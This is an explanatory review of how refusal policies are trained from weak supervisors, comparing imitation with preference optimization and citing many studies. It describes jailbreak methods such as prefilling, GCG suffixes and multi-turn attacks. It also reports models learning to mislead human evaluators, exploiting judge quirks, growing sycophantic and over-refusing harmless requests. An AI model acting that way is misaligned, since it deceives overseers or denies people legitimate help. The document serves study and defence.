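# Training refusal policies from weak supervisors: imitation compared with preference optimization

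## What does it mean to teach refusal with a weak judge?

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answers most requests and declines the rest. Its refusal policy is the pattern of which requests it declines. A model does not learn a dependable policy from the text it is first trained to predict, so developers add one in a second phase of training, either by giving the model good responses to copy or by rewarding the responses that a judge prefers. Usually people or a more capable model supply those responses and judgments. In weak-to-strong training, a less capable model (the weak model) supervises a more capable one (the student). The weak model acts as a teacher when it writes responses for the student and as a judge when it rates responses.

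### The two refusal errors

A refusal policy can fail in two ways. Harmful compliance means answering a request in a way that helps someone do damage. Over-refusal means declining a harmless request, such as a programmer's question about how to "kill" a frozen process. Counting refusals cannot distinguish a careful model from a useless one, because a model that declined everything would never comply with a harmful request.

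Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, classified each response as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. They then measured how often models refused benign prompts and how often they answered toxic prompts unsafely. Across 21 open-weight models, the two rates had almost no correlation (r = −0.032). On OR-Bench, a test set that includes many harmless requests worded like dangerous ones, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of the benign prompts and answered 0.30% of the toxic ones unsafely. DeepSeek-R1-7B did the opposite, refusing 0.26% of the benign prompts and answering 29.71% of the toxic ones unsafely. Airavata-7B had high rates of both errors, at 40.70% and 11.70%. Qwen-2.5-7B stayed under 1% on both, so a low rate of one error does not require a high rate of the other.

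The measured rates depend on the grader and the prompts. Hasan and Biswas had two other language models label the responses, and these agreed well about over-refusal but differed substantially about harmful compliance. The rates also look worse on harder prompts. On requests touching Korean national security, *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) reports no model with both harmful compliance under 15% and over-refusal under 2%. Claude and GPT models complied with few harmful requests but over-refused more, by amounts that varied a good deal between models. Open-weight models such as DeepSeek V3.2 tended to comply with more harmful requests and over-refuse less.

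### Why a weaker model does the supervising

The idea of using a weak model as supervisor comes from a worry about human raters. Training on human feedback works when the raters can tell a good response from a bad one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a study from OpenAI, pointed out that a model more capable than its raters might write a million lines of intricate code, and the raters could not reliably tell whether it was safe to run. Refusals raise the same difficulty, because a supervisor may need chemistry it never learned to tell whether a question about one step of a laboratory procedure is routine or sinister.

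Burns and colleagues wanted an experiment they could run now, so they used a small model in place of the human and a large model in place of the superhuman system. They fine-tuned the small model (trained it further on one task) with correct labels, then collected its predictions on examples it had not seen. They trained the large model on those predictions, including the mistakes, and called the result the student. Finally, they trained the same large model on correct labels instead, producing a ceiling model that shows how well it can do with sound supervision.

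A large student model could outperform its weak supervisor if it already understands the task well from earlier training, because the weak labels would then only have to point it towards what it knows. But the student is trained to reproduce the labels, so it may learn the supervisor's errors too. These errors depend on the example rather than being random noise. If a weak judge flags every request that mentions chlorine, a capable student can learn that rule perfectly.

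Burns and colleagues list two gaps in their analogy. Future models will probably represent human behaviour very well and may easily imitate human mistakes, whereas today's student models may not have learned how small networks go wrong. Today's students have also seen human-level work in their training text, which may make that level of skill artificially easy to elicit. Both gaps would make current results look better than the eventual ones. Refusal seems especially exposed to the second, since the training text presumably contains many polite refusals.

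Another reason to use a weak judge is to save money. Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, used a judge with only 125 million parameters because it costs far less than human raters or a top-tier model. Their student models were 10 to 100 times its size.

### Four signals about one request

Suppose a user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and we already have two candidate responses. The right behaviour is to answer, despite the alarming words in the request, because the answer keeps people safe. Response A declines to discuss dangerous chemicals. Response B warns against mixing bleach with ammonia or acidic descalers, explains that both mixtures give off toxic gas, and tells the reader to get into fresh air if it happens. A weak model's judgement of this request can take four forms. The table gives invented examples of each, from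 a weak model that understands the request and from one that mistakes it for a search for poison.

| Signal | Weak model that understands the request | Weak model that mistakes it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak-written demonstration | Its own short warning, which may leave out a combination | Its own refusal |
| Weak-selected demonstration | Response B, word for word | Response A, word for word |
| Pairwise judgment | B over A | A over B |
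| Scalar judgment | B scores 8 out of 10, A scores 3 | B scores 2, A scores 9 |

*MACPO* (Lyu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) is a clear example of training on demonstrations written by a weak model. The researchers trained weak teachers of 7 to 8 billion parameters on good answers, had them answer a fresh set of questions, and began training a 70-billion-parameter student on those answers. In that step, the answers the student learns from are limited by the teachers' own writing ability.

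A demonstration selected by a weak model avoids that limit, because the text can come from a better source. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026) compared set-ups that included one of this kind. The weak model chose one response from each existing pair, and the student learned to reproduce the chosen response. The student's training did not use the rejected responses.

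A pairwise judgment includes both the preferred and the rejected response, so the student also learns what to move away from. The judge doesn't have to state its verdict in words. Osooli and colleagues calculate a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns. They take the average log-probability per word-piece for each response, subtract one from the other, and convert the difference into a number between 0 and 1. With averages of −1.2 for B and −1.6 for A, the confidence in B is about 0.60. A value near 0.5 means that the judge barely favors either response. This measure might favor refusals, since a stock refusal consists of very predictable words.

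Tao and Li used a related method to get scalar judgments. They trained their small model on pairs that people had ranked, then scored each response by the logarithm of the factor by which this training had changed its probability, times a constant. If the training made response B 1.5 times as likely and response A half as likely, then with a constant of 1, B scores 0.41 and A scores −0.69. Tao and Li kept only the order of the two scores, so their student learned from pairwise judgments, and a small difference counted as much as a large one. A reward model, which is trained to score responses, normally retains the size of the difference. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, the scores in this example give B a 75% chance of being preferred.

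The form of the question can matter as much as the judge. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested general-purpose language models as judges by asking them either to pick the best of four responses or to rate each one on an absolute scale, and reported whichever method worked better for each model. A judge that must choose between two needless refusals will endorse one of them, whereas a judge that rates each response can mark both as poor. Asking only which response is less harmful doesn't help either. A refusal hardly ever contains anything harmful, so on the cleaning question a judge that applies the criterion narrowly could prefer response A without misunderstanding the request.

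### Performance gap recovered

To say how far a student gets beyond its supervisor, researchers use the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

In an invented case, the weak model handles 70% of test requests correctly, the student 80% and the ceiling model 90%. The student recovers 10 of the 20 points between the weak and ceiling models, so its PGR is 50%. A PGR of 0% means the student only matched its supervisor, and 100% means it did as well as it would have with correct labels. PGR is negative when the student does worse than its supervisor.

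Because PGR is a ratio, it is unstable when the gap between the weak model and the ceiling is small. If the weak model scores 88% and the ceiling 90%, a one-point change in the student's score moves the PGR by 50 percentage points. For refusals, a single accuracy figure also mixes two errors, harmful compliance and over-refusal. Suppose harmful compliance is 20% for the weak model, 4% for the ceiling and 12% for the student, which gives a PGR of 50%. If over-refusal is 5% for the weak model, 3% for the ceiling and 9% for the student, the PGR for that error is −200%. The student became safer partly by refusing more often, which a single accuracy figure would not show.

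### What the experiments measure

The percentages that go into a PGR can come from three different tests. In classification, a model reads a request and labels it safe or unsafe. In ranking, it reads a request with two responses and picks the better one. In generation, it writes a response to a request, and graders check whether it refused and whether it should have. Only this last test directly measures a refusal policy. Doing well at classification or ranking does not establish that a model will refuse correctly when it writes responses, and there is decent evidence of a gap in both cases.

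The most direct evidence on classification comes from assistants that receive video from a user's camera. In *Safety for Whom?*, Han, Jeon and colleagues (2026) gave nine models harmful spoken requests with video, and separately asked each model what the user intended and who might get hurt. Models refused 50.2% of the requests they had understood and 24.4% of the others. Understanding helped, but half of the understood requests still got an unsafe answer. Gemini 3 Flash understood 70.7% of the requests and answered about half of those. When asked to help record someone secretly, it suggested hiding places for the camera, even though it identified the privacy harm when questioned separately. VITA-1.5, an open model, refused 26% of the requests but had understood only about a sixth of the ones it refused. Every request was harmful, so the experiment doesn't measure over-refusal.

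Text-only models can show the opposite mismatch. *SG-Bench* (Mou, Zhang and Ye, 2024) tested 13 of them and found that most were worse at judging safety than at answering safely. So a poor score as a classifier does not prove that a model refuses badly.

Some of the most striking weak-to-strong results come from ranking. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that two researchers spent seven days tuning known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23, after which a team of nine Claude agents reached 0.97 in five days. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of the same work, Wen, Qiu and colleagues explain that the student decided which of two chat responses was better and did not have to write any. When they tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, the gain was half a point, within the noise.

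A judge that ranks responses well can still train a model badly. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning with each of two judges whose ranking scores were nearly identical (74.1% and 74.7% on one benchmark, 87.9% and 88.5% on another). The model kept improving under one judge, but under the other its quality collapsed even as its reward rose steadily. The second judge had more often picked the right response for a bad reason, such as its bullet points, and Lai and colleagues think the model learned to exploit those reasons. They tested general tasks, science, code and instruction-following, so the result applies to refusals only by analogy. For example, a judge that prefers the right refusals because they sound apologetic would score well on a ranking test but could still train a student to apologise.

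Ranking scores are of some use as a guide. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 ready-made responses, and the models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of their picks. The scores were less predictive when 17 of the reward models were used to train a model by reinforcement learning. Very low scorers did worse, but above a modest level the scores made little difference, and judges built from a different base model than the student's often failed to improve it at all. In reinforcement learning, the judge no longer chooses from a fixed set of responses, because the student keeps producing new ones shaped by whatever the judge has rewarded so far.

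Even experiments that grade generated text may not count refusals. Tao and Li scored their students' responses with a large reward model and had GPT-4 compare them for helpfulness and harmlessness. Both methods measure overall quality, so a student could improve on either while needlessly refusing more often.

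## What does a student learn from a demonstration, and what from a judgment?

Training changes a student by lowering a loss, which measures how far the student's behaviour is from what the training data specify. The choice of loss therefore determines what the student can learn from a weak model's demonstrations or judgments.

### Copying a response

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Write x for the user's request and π(y | x) for the probability that the student, on receiving x, writes the response y. That probability is the product of the probabilities of y's tokens, each taken given the tokens before it. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts the student to reduce

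L_SFT = −Σⱼ log π(yⱼ | x, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁)

where yⱼ is the j-th token of the demonstration, the sum runs over all its tokens, and log is the natural logarithm. A token to which the student already gave probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, and an unlikely token adds a lot.

Suppose a weak teacher mistakes the question about mixing cleaning products for a search for poison and demonstrates the reply "I can't discuss that." If the student gives the four words probabilities of 0.2, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the loss is about 2.04, and the first word accounts for 1.61 of it. Training on this demonstration therefore mainly raises the probability of the opening word, because the student can already predict the rest of the refusal once it has started.

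The formula doesn't account for whether the demonstration was right, so a sound refusal and a needless one affect the student in the same way. The student also learns the teacher's inconsistency. If a teacher refuses 30% of some kind of request more or less at random, the student with the lowest loss refuses 30% of them too. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the drawback with a misconception that half of all people hold. A good model should know about the misconception but should not assert it half the time.

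A weak-selected demonstration goes into the same formula. Only the source of y changes.

### Scoring responses with a reward model

A pairwise judgment gives the student no particular text to reproduce. In the usual pipeline, developers first train a reward model, whose score for a response y to a request x is r(x, y). They connect scores to verdicts through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

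P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives the leader 73%, and a lead of three points gives it 95%. With y_w for the response the judge preferred and y_l for the one it rejected, the reward model's loss on a pair is

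L_R = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

The loss is 0.31 when the reward model scores the winner one point above the loser, and 1.31 when it scores the winner one point below.

Minimizing this loss makes the recorded verdicts as probable as possible, just as minimizing L_SFT does for tokens. A reward model therefore imitates the judge, including its mistakes. If a weak judge prefers needless refusals to good answers 80% of the time, the best-fitting reward model scores the refusals 1.39 points higher. Collecting more verdicts from the same judge makes that estimate more precise but does not correct the judge's bias.

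The formula also depends only on differences between scores. Adding five points to the score of every response to a request changes no prediction, so a reward model trained on pairs cannot learn that both responses were bad.

### Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift

The student then writes its own responses, the reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of whatever scored well. Left alone, this would push the student towards odd text that happens to score highly, so developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. As Rafailov and colleagues set it out, the student maximizes

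average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The average runs over the student's own responses. π₀ is a frozen copy of the student from before this stage, usually the model that SFT produced. KL(π ‖ π₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] over the student's responses; it is zero when the student hasn't changed and grows as the student drifts from π₀. β sets how heavily the objective penalizes this drift. The penalty keeps the student's responses close to text that the reward model scores accurately, and it stops the student from giving one high-scoring answer to everything.

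This problem has an exact solution, at least on paper:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Each response's starting probability is multiplied by a factor that depends on its score, and Z(x) is the number that makes the resulting probabilities add up to 1.

A hypothetical student answers the cleaning question 60% of the time and needlessly refuses the rest, so its odds of answering are 1.5 to 1. If the reward model scores every answer one point higher than every refusal, training multiplies those odds by exp(1/β), which raises the answering rate to 80% with β = 1 and 99% with β = 0.25. If it instead scores every refusal one point higher, the same two settings lower the rate to 36% and 3%, because the reward model alone determines the direction of the change and the penalty only limits its size.

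### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the exact solution also works backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the trained student:

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is awkward to compute, because it sums over every possible response. But it depends only on the request, so it cancels when we subtract one response's reward from another's, and the Bradley–Terry model needs nothing except that difference. Substituting into L_R gives the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

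L_DPO = −log σ( β log[π(y_w | x)/π₀(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x)/π₀(y_l | x)] )

There is no separate reward model and no need to sample from the student during training. The student's own change in probability serves as the score. (Tao and Li's scalar judgments are this same expression applied to the weak model.)

At the start of training the student equals π₀, so both logarithms are zero and the student gives the judge's verdict a probability of 0.5. If β = 1 and training then doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, the probability of the verdict rises to 0.8, and the pair's weight in the next update falls from 0.5 to 0.2. DPO therefore gives the most weight to pairs that the student still ranks differently from the judge. When the judge is weaker than the student, the student will have ranked some of those pairs correctly.

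*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) drops the frozen reference model, scores each response by its average log-probability per token, and requires the preferred response to outscore the rejected one by a fixed margin.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that DPO produces the same student as training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning, if reward models and students can represent the same set of scoring functions and the training is exact. In practice, using a reward model tends to produce a better student, even though passing judgments through one can only lose information. Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations by training models to write summaries, and found the most support for the idea that a model that judges text is often simpler to learn than one that writes it. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among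 students that would do well under some simple reward model.

This is encouraging for weak judges, because noticing that a response about bleach doesn't mention ammonia is easier than writing a complete response. But the experiment doesn't quite show that a small model can do the checking, because its reward models had the same architecture as the students and started from the same trained model.

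### A toy model of training on winners

A simple arithmetic model illustrates how learning from demonstrations differs from learning from judgments when the supervisor makes mistakes. The model leaves out nearly everything about neural networks.

Suppose the student gives a good response to some request with probability p. It writes two responses, and a weak judge picks one. If exactly one is good, the judge picks it with probability q. The student then trains on the picked responses until the proportion of good responses it produces matches the proportion among those picked.

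Both responses are good with probability p², and then the judge can't go wrong. One is good and the other bad with probability 2p(1 − p), and then the judge is right with probability q. If both are bad, the judge can't help. The student's new rate of good responses is therefore

p′ = p² + 2p(1 − p)q

and subtracting p gives the change:

p′ − p = p(1 − p)(2q − 1)

The factor p(1 − p) reflects how often the student's two responses differ in quality. It is largest at p = 0.5 and zero when the student always or never gets the request right. The factor 2q − 1 measures the judge's advantage over a coin toss, and it is negative when q is below 0.5. Repeating the procedure from p = 0.6, with new responses each time, gives the following rates.

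| Judge's accuracy q | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.31 |

This procedure is technically SFT on selected responses, but it is a fair stand-in for preference optimization because the student writes the responses and the judge only chooses between them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses the general version, in which a judge picks one of K samples by the Bradley–Terry rule and the model is retrained on the picks. With K = 2 and only two kinds of response, its formula reduces to the one above. The paper proves that as K grows, the result of t rounds of this retraining approaches that of reinforcement learning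 with β = 1/t. In that limit, the student with the 0.7 judge reaches 0.95 after three rounds, compared with 0.85 when the judge picks from pairs.

Suppose instead that the weak model writes the responses, and a fraction t of them are good. A student that copies them will end up with a rate near t, whatever its rate was before training, unless it generalizes past the teacher's errors. One line of theory links this generalization to how badly the student fits the teacher's labels. So two abilities of the weak model matter, writing good responses (t) and choosing between responses (q), and a model that is good at one may be bad at the other.

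### Judging can lift a student above what the judge could write

In the toy model, a student trained on a weak model's judgments improves whenever q is above 0.5, whatever the value of t. Suppose the weak model writes good responses half the time (t = 0.5) and picks the better response 70% of the time (q = 0.7). A student that starts at 0.6 falls to 0.5 if it copies the weak model, but reaches 0.85 in three rounds if the weak model acts as judge. If t and q were both 0.55, copying the weak model would still make this student worse, while training on its judgments would still help.

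Imitation works better when the teacher writes well or the student rarely responds well at the start. A teacher at t = 0.9 brings the student to about 0.9 in one round, while the judge at q = 0.7 needs four. If the student responds well only 1% of the time, one round with even a q = 0.9 judge raises that to less than 2%, because there is rarely a good response to pick. This is presumably part of the reason preference optimization usually follows a round of SFT.

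Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, ran an experiment close to the toy model, using a form of reinforcement learning that scores several responses to the same prompt and favours those above the group's average. They measured the judge by J, the share of good responses it approves minus the share of bad responses it approves. If a judge marks each response pass or fail independently and breaks ties by coin toss, J equals 2q − 1. Rad and colleagues derived that the student improves whenever J is above zero, and that noise in the verdicts slows the improvement without changing where it ends.

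To check this, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 Python problems, used test suites to judge its solutions, and flipped some of the verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems on the first try. After training, it solved 20.8% with clean verdicts, 18.6% with J = 0.7, and 13.4% with J = 0, where the verdicts carried no information. With J = −0.1 (q = 0.45), it solved 0.16%.

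The collapse at J = −0.1 is surprising because the judge is only slightly worse than chance. Rad and colleagues suspect that part of it comes from responses that grew too long and got zero reward for exceeding the limit. The claim that noise affects only speed is less secure, since training stopped after 1,410 steps with the curves still apart. q also doesn't capture everything. At J = 0.3, the student reached 16.0% with a judge that missed 70% of the correct programs, but only 14.6% with one that passed 70% of the wrong programs.

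### Judging amplifies errors where the judge is worse than chance

A weak judge's errors tend to cluster, as with the one that flags every mention of chlorine, so q differs between kinds of request. Suppose q is 0.7 on 80% of requests and 0.3 on the rest, and the student starts by responding well 60% of the time on both groups. After three rounds, it responds well 85% of the time on the first group but 31% on the second, about half its starting rate. The overall rate still rises from 60% to 74%, so training looks successful if only the average is measured. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, looked for errors that are concentrated in this way where the weak model lacks knowledge.

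If a teacher writes good responses to only 40% of the requests in its blind spot, a student that copies it falls to about 40% on those requests and stays there, however long it trains. But a student trained with a judge at q = 0.3 gets worse with every round, and in the limit it never gives a good response.

The same pattern appears in reinforcement learning on a learned reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how much such training changes the frequency of any bad behaviour. Applied to needless refusals that start with probability p, and in the notation used above, the change is

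p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z(x)

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the needless refusals and m₀ is its average over the other responses. The factor p(1 − p) is back, and the sign depends on which group the reward model favours.

Shapira and colleagues studied sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's false belief. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they collected 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then drew N new responses per question from a standard model and kept the one with the highest score. As N rose, agreement became more common on the questions where the reward model scored it higher and less common on the others. This is better evidence than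 Rad and colleagues' coin flips because the errors came from the reward models themselves. However, it concerns agreement rather than refusal, and the reward models weren't chosen for being weak.

Shapira and colleagues also found that a judge that ranks most pairs correctly can still make the student refuse more, a complication that does not appear in the toy model. When β is small, exp(r/β) grows so steeply with the score r that a few needless refusals with extremely high scores can outweigh many with ordinary scores.

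### Where the assumptions fail

The toy model assumes that the two responses are independent draws from the student, that the student imitates the winners fully, and that q stays fixed. Real training violates all three assumptions to some degree.

Independence matters because p applies to each request separately. A student that always responds well to 60% of requests and always badly to the other 40% has an average of 0.6, as in the table, but its two responses to any one request are always equally good or equally bad, so it learns nothing from the judge's choice between them. A student that refuses any request containing certain words could well behave like this. Rad and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, reinforcement learning can't select a response that the student has no chance of writing. A demonstration can introduce such a response.

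The assumption also fails when the pairs come from outside the student. Tao and Li's student, for instance, learned from pairs in an existing dataset. There, p describes whoever wrote the dataset, and because the pairs don't change as the student does, there is no second round in which gains or errors could compound.

Developers deliberately prevent full imitation. Rad and colleagues show that a penalty for drift makes the student settle at an intermediate point, better than the starting model if J is positive and worse if J is negative. Ferbach and colleagues get a similar effect by mixing reference data into each round. If half of the toy student's training data always come from its starting model, it levels off at about 0.69 with the 0.7 judge and 0.50 with the 0.3 judge, instead of approaching 1 and 0. Anchoring therefore protects the student from a bad judge but removes most of the gain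 from a good one.

DPO can depart from imitation in a more harmful way. Its loss falls as long as the gap between winner and loser widens, even if both become less likely and other responses become more likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" to "Never" on one prompt at a time. The average probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, while words including "Yes" became more likely. When they used DPO to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a set of such requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The student got worse even though the judgments correctly favoured refusal.

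Razin and colleagues traced the effect to pairs whose two responses the model represents similarly. Two differently worded refusals are probably such a pair. Removing the most similar pairs prevented the damage and worked better than adding an SFT term for the winning response to the DPO loss, a common remedy that Lyu and colleagues use.

A fixed q is probably the least realistic assumption. As the student improves, its good and bad responses may become harder to tell apart, and Tao and Li found that both their small judge and GPT-4 became unreliable when two responses were close in quality. That would push q towards 0.5 and stall the student. Worse, the student may learn to fool the judge. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compares training on an imperfect reward with training on one that tracks correctness. The model trained on the imperfect reward learned to persuade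 human evaluators even when it was wrong. With the accurate reward, correctness rose while human approval barely increased or even fell, and evaluators accepted wrong answers much less often.

The judge can change too, for example if developers retrain it on text from the student. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) extends the analysis of repeated selection to preferences that shift along with the model. The loop can then settle at a different point than it would with a fixed judge. In the toy model, if the judge's accuracy is 0.7 in the first round, 0.5 in the second and 0.3 in the third, the student rises from 0.60 to 0.70, stays there for a round, and then falls to 0.61.

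## How do the two kinds of training shape refusals when the supervision is sound?

In the toy model, every error came from the supervisor. Real refusal training also produces errors when the supervisor is right about every request, and researchers who use a weak supervisor could easily attribute those errors to its weakness. None of the experiments below used a supervisor chosen for being weak.

### Refusals that happen only at the start

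Demonstrated refusals tend to open with the same few words, like "I'm sorry, but I can't". A student that copies them learns to refuse at the beginning of a response and rarely learns to stop partway through one. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) calls this refusal position bias. The researchers tested two Llama 3 chat models on 800 harmful queries each, using six kinds of jailbreak (wording or formatting that gets a model to answer what it would normally refuse). The 8-billion-parameter model produced a refusal word within its first five tokens 478 times and after that point twice. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the counts were 441 and 2.

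The bias is consistent with the SFT loss, since most of the loss on a stock refusal came from its first word. The student has to decide whether to refuse from the request alone, before it has written anything that would reveal the harm, and it has not been trained to stop once it starts to comply. Attackers exploit this by prefilling: they write the first words of a compliant response themselves and let the model continue.

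As a remedy, the researchers put the beginning of a harmful response, cut off at a random point, before each demonstrated refusal, and trained the student only on the refusal. They also trained it to give the word "sorry" a high probability after every token of the harmful response. Llama 3 70B gave harmful responses to an average of 70.6% of the attacks after ordinary SFT and 8.8% after the modified training. Adding the harmful openings without the "sorry" training was enough against some attacks but did not help against one that hides the request in a code-completion task, which succeeded 86% of the time without the openings and 88% with them.

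As a side effect, over-refusal rose from 18.8% to 64.0% on XSTest, a test set of harmless questions with alarming words. Adding 200 XSTest examples to the training data brought it down to 18.0%, while harmful compliance under attack rose only to 13.2%. The researchers measured the 18.0% on the rest of XSTest, so the fix may work less well on other harmless prompts.

### What the wording of a refusal teaches

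A demonstration that correctly refuses a harmful request can still teach over-refusal through its wording. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split refusals into a stock statement ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request. They trained four base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, and varied only the form of the refusals. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B. AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct contain harmful requests, and OKTest, like XSTest, contains harmless ones that look harmful. A partial refusal of a harmless request counts as over-refusal.

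| Refusals in the training data | Harmful compliance (AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct) | Over-refusal (XSTest, OKTest) |
|---|---|---|
| Statement, then rationale | 2%, 2% | 61%, 59% |
| Statement at the end | 2%, 4% | 40%, 46% |
| Statement only | 3%, 2% | 52%, 56% |
| Rationale only | 2%, 6% | 29%, 40% |
| Rationale that names the requested act | 4%, 5% | 20%, 28% |

The model trained on statements and rationales refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, while the one trained on rationales alone gave instructions. Dropping the statement reduced safety slightly, and more so on Mistral-7B, where compliance on MaliciousInstruct rose from 0% to 6%. On four jailbreak-style tests, the two kinds of training performed about equally well.

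As a control, Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every rationale, and over-refusal rose to 56% on XSTest and 54% on OKTest, nearly as high as with the apology. So most of the increase comes from having a fixed opening, whatever it means. Kim and Kim think the student comes to associate the repeated opening with surface features of harmful requests, such as the word "kill". Their direct test of this gives weaker evidence. When they attached the refusal statement only to training requests containing "shoot", compliance with harmless "shoot" questions fell from 88% to 72%, but for "kill" it fell from 82% to 76%, a difference of three prompts out of 50.

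Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, explain in terms of gradients why over-refusal can arise from correct labels. A gradient is the direction in which a training example's loss rises fastest, and training moves the student's parameters the opposite way. Take a harmless prompt that looks dangerous. Let g_ref be the gradient for a refusal of it, g_ans the gradient for a helpful answer, and ḡ the combined gradient from the harmful requests in the training data. A small training step of size η on the harmful requests changes the log-odds of refusing the harmless prompt, relative to answering it, by about

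η (g_ref − g_ans) · ḡ

This is positive when refusing the harmless prompt requires much the same parameter changes as refusing the harmful ones. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, Chen and colleagues found that the gradients of the harmful requests resembled g_ref more than g_ans. Refusals are so alike that their gradients point in similar directions and add up, whereas the gradients of helpful answers are more scattered.

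Demonstrating answers to borderline prompts can reduce over-refusal, but not in every model. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on 200 harmful requests, 200 ordinary ones and 100 harmless ones that models tend to refuse. On the hard part of OR-Bench, over-refusal fell from 74% to 34% for Llama-2-7B-Chat but rose from 38% to 42% for Gemma-7B-it. The rates fell to 23% and 30% when they removed the directions shared by the harmful refusals from the borderline prompts' gradients and added a term that separates harmful from borderline prompts inside the model. The choice of demonstrations also matters for reasoning models. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that one safety dataset, STAR-1, made such models safer, while two others had limited or negative effects.

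A weak teacher could therefore decide every case correctly and still produce an over-refusing student, simply because it writes every refusal the same way.

### Why DPO may be poorly suited to refusals

DPO has a different weakness, which Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, trace to its gradient. Write ρ_s for the factor by which training has changed the probability of the refusal, and ρ_h for the same factor for the harmful response. DPO's push towards the refusal and its push away from the harmful response both carry the weight

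w = ρ_h^β / (ρ_s^β + ρ_h^β)

which starts at 0.5. Suppose that β = 0.5, the value Zhao and colleagues used, and that training has made the harmful response a hundred times less likely without changing the refusal. Then w = 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09. The push towards refusing has lost more than four-fifths of its strength, and the student is no more likely to refuse than it was at the start. Under SFT, the corresponding weight stays at 1.

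Probability can also shift to other responses, as when training on "No" and "Never" made "Yes" more likely, and here it may shift to a harmful response in different words. Zhao and colleagues derive both points for single-token responses, so the argument is only suggestive for longer ones. But they found that after a harmful opening, their DPO model gave refusals a lower probability than the original model did.

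Their alternative, DOOR, uses SFT to teach the model to refuse after a harmful opening, and a separate term to lower the probability of the harmful response relative to the starting model. A variant, W-DOOR, gives extra weight to words such as "cannot" that mark the turn towards refusing. All the methods also included training on ordinary helpful answers.

The results support the criticism for prefilling but hardly at all for other attacks. The original Llama-3-8B continued prefilled harmful openings 54.7% of the time. The rate was 21.0% after DPO, 7.1% after SFT, 5.5% after DOOR and 3.4% after W-DOOR. But the SFT model had been trained on harmful openings, which prepared it for this attack. Against GCG, an attack that adds a machine-optimized string to the request, DPO and SFT were almost level (13.3% and 14.3%). In conversations that lead up to the harmful request over several turns, they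 were also almost level on Llama (52.1% and 51.1%), and DPO did better on Gemma-2-2B (44.6% against 50.5%).

DPO also refused more on XSTest, at 45.6% against 39.6% for SFT on Llama. These rates look too high for harmless prompts alone and may include XSTest's unsafe prompts, so the differences between methods are more informative than the levels. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* also ran DPO on its own data and found that it helped against most attacks but not the code-completion attack.

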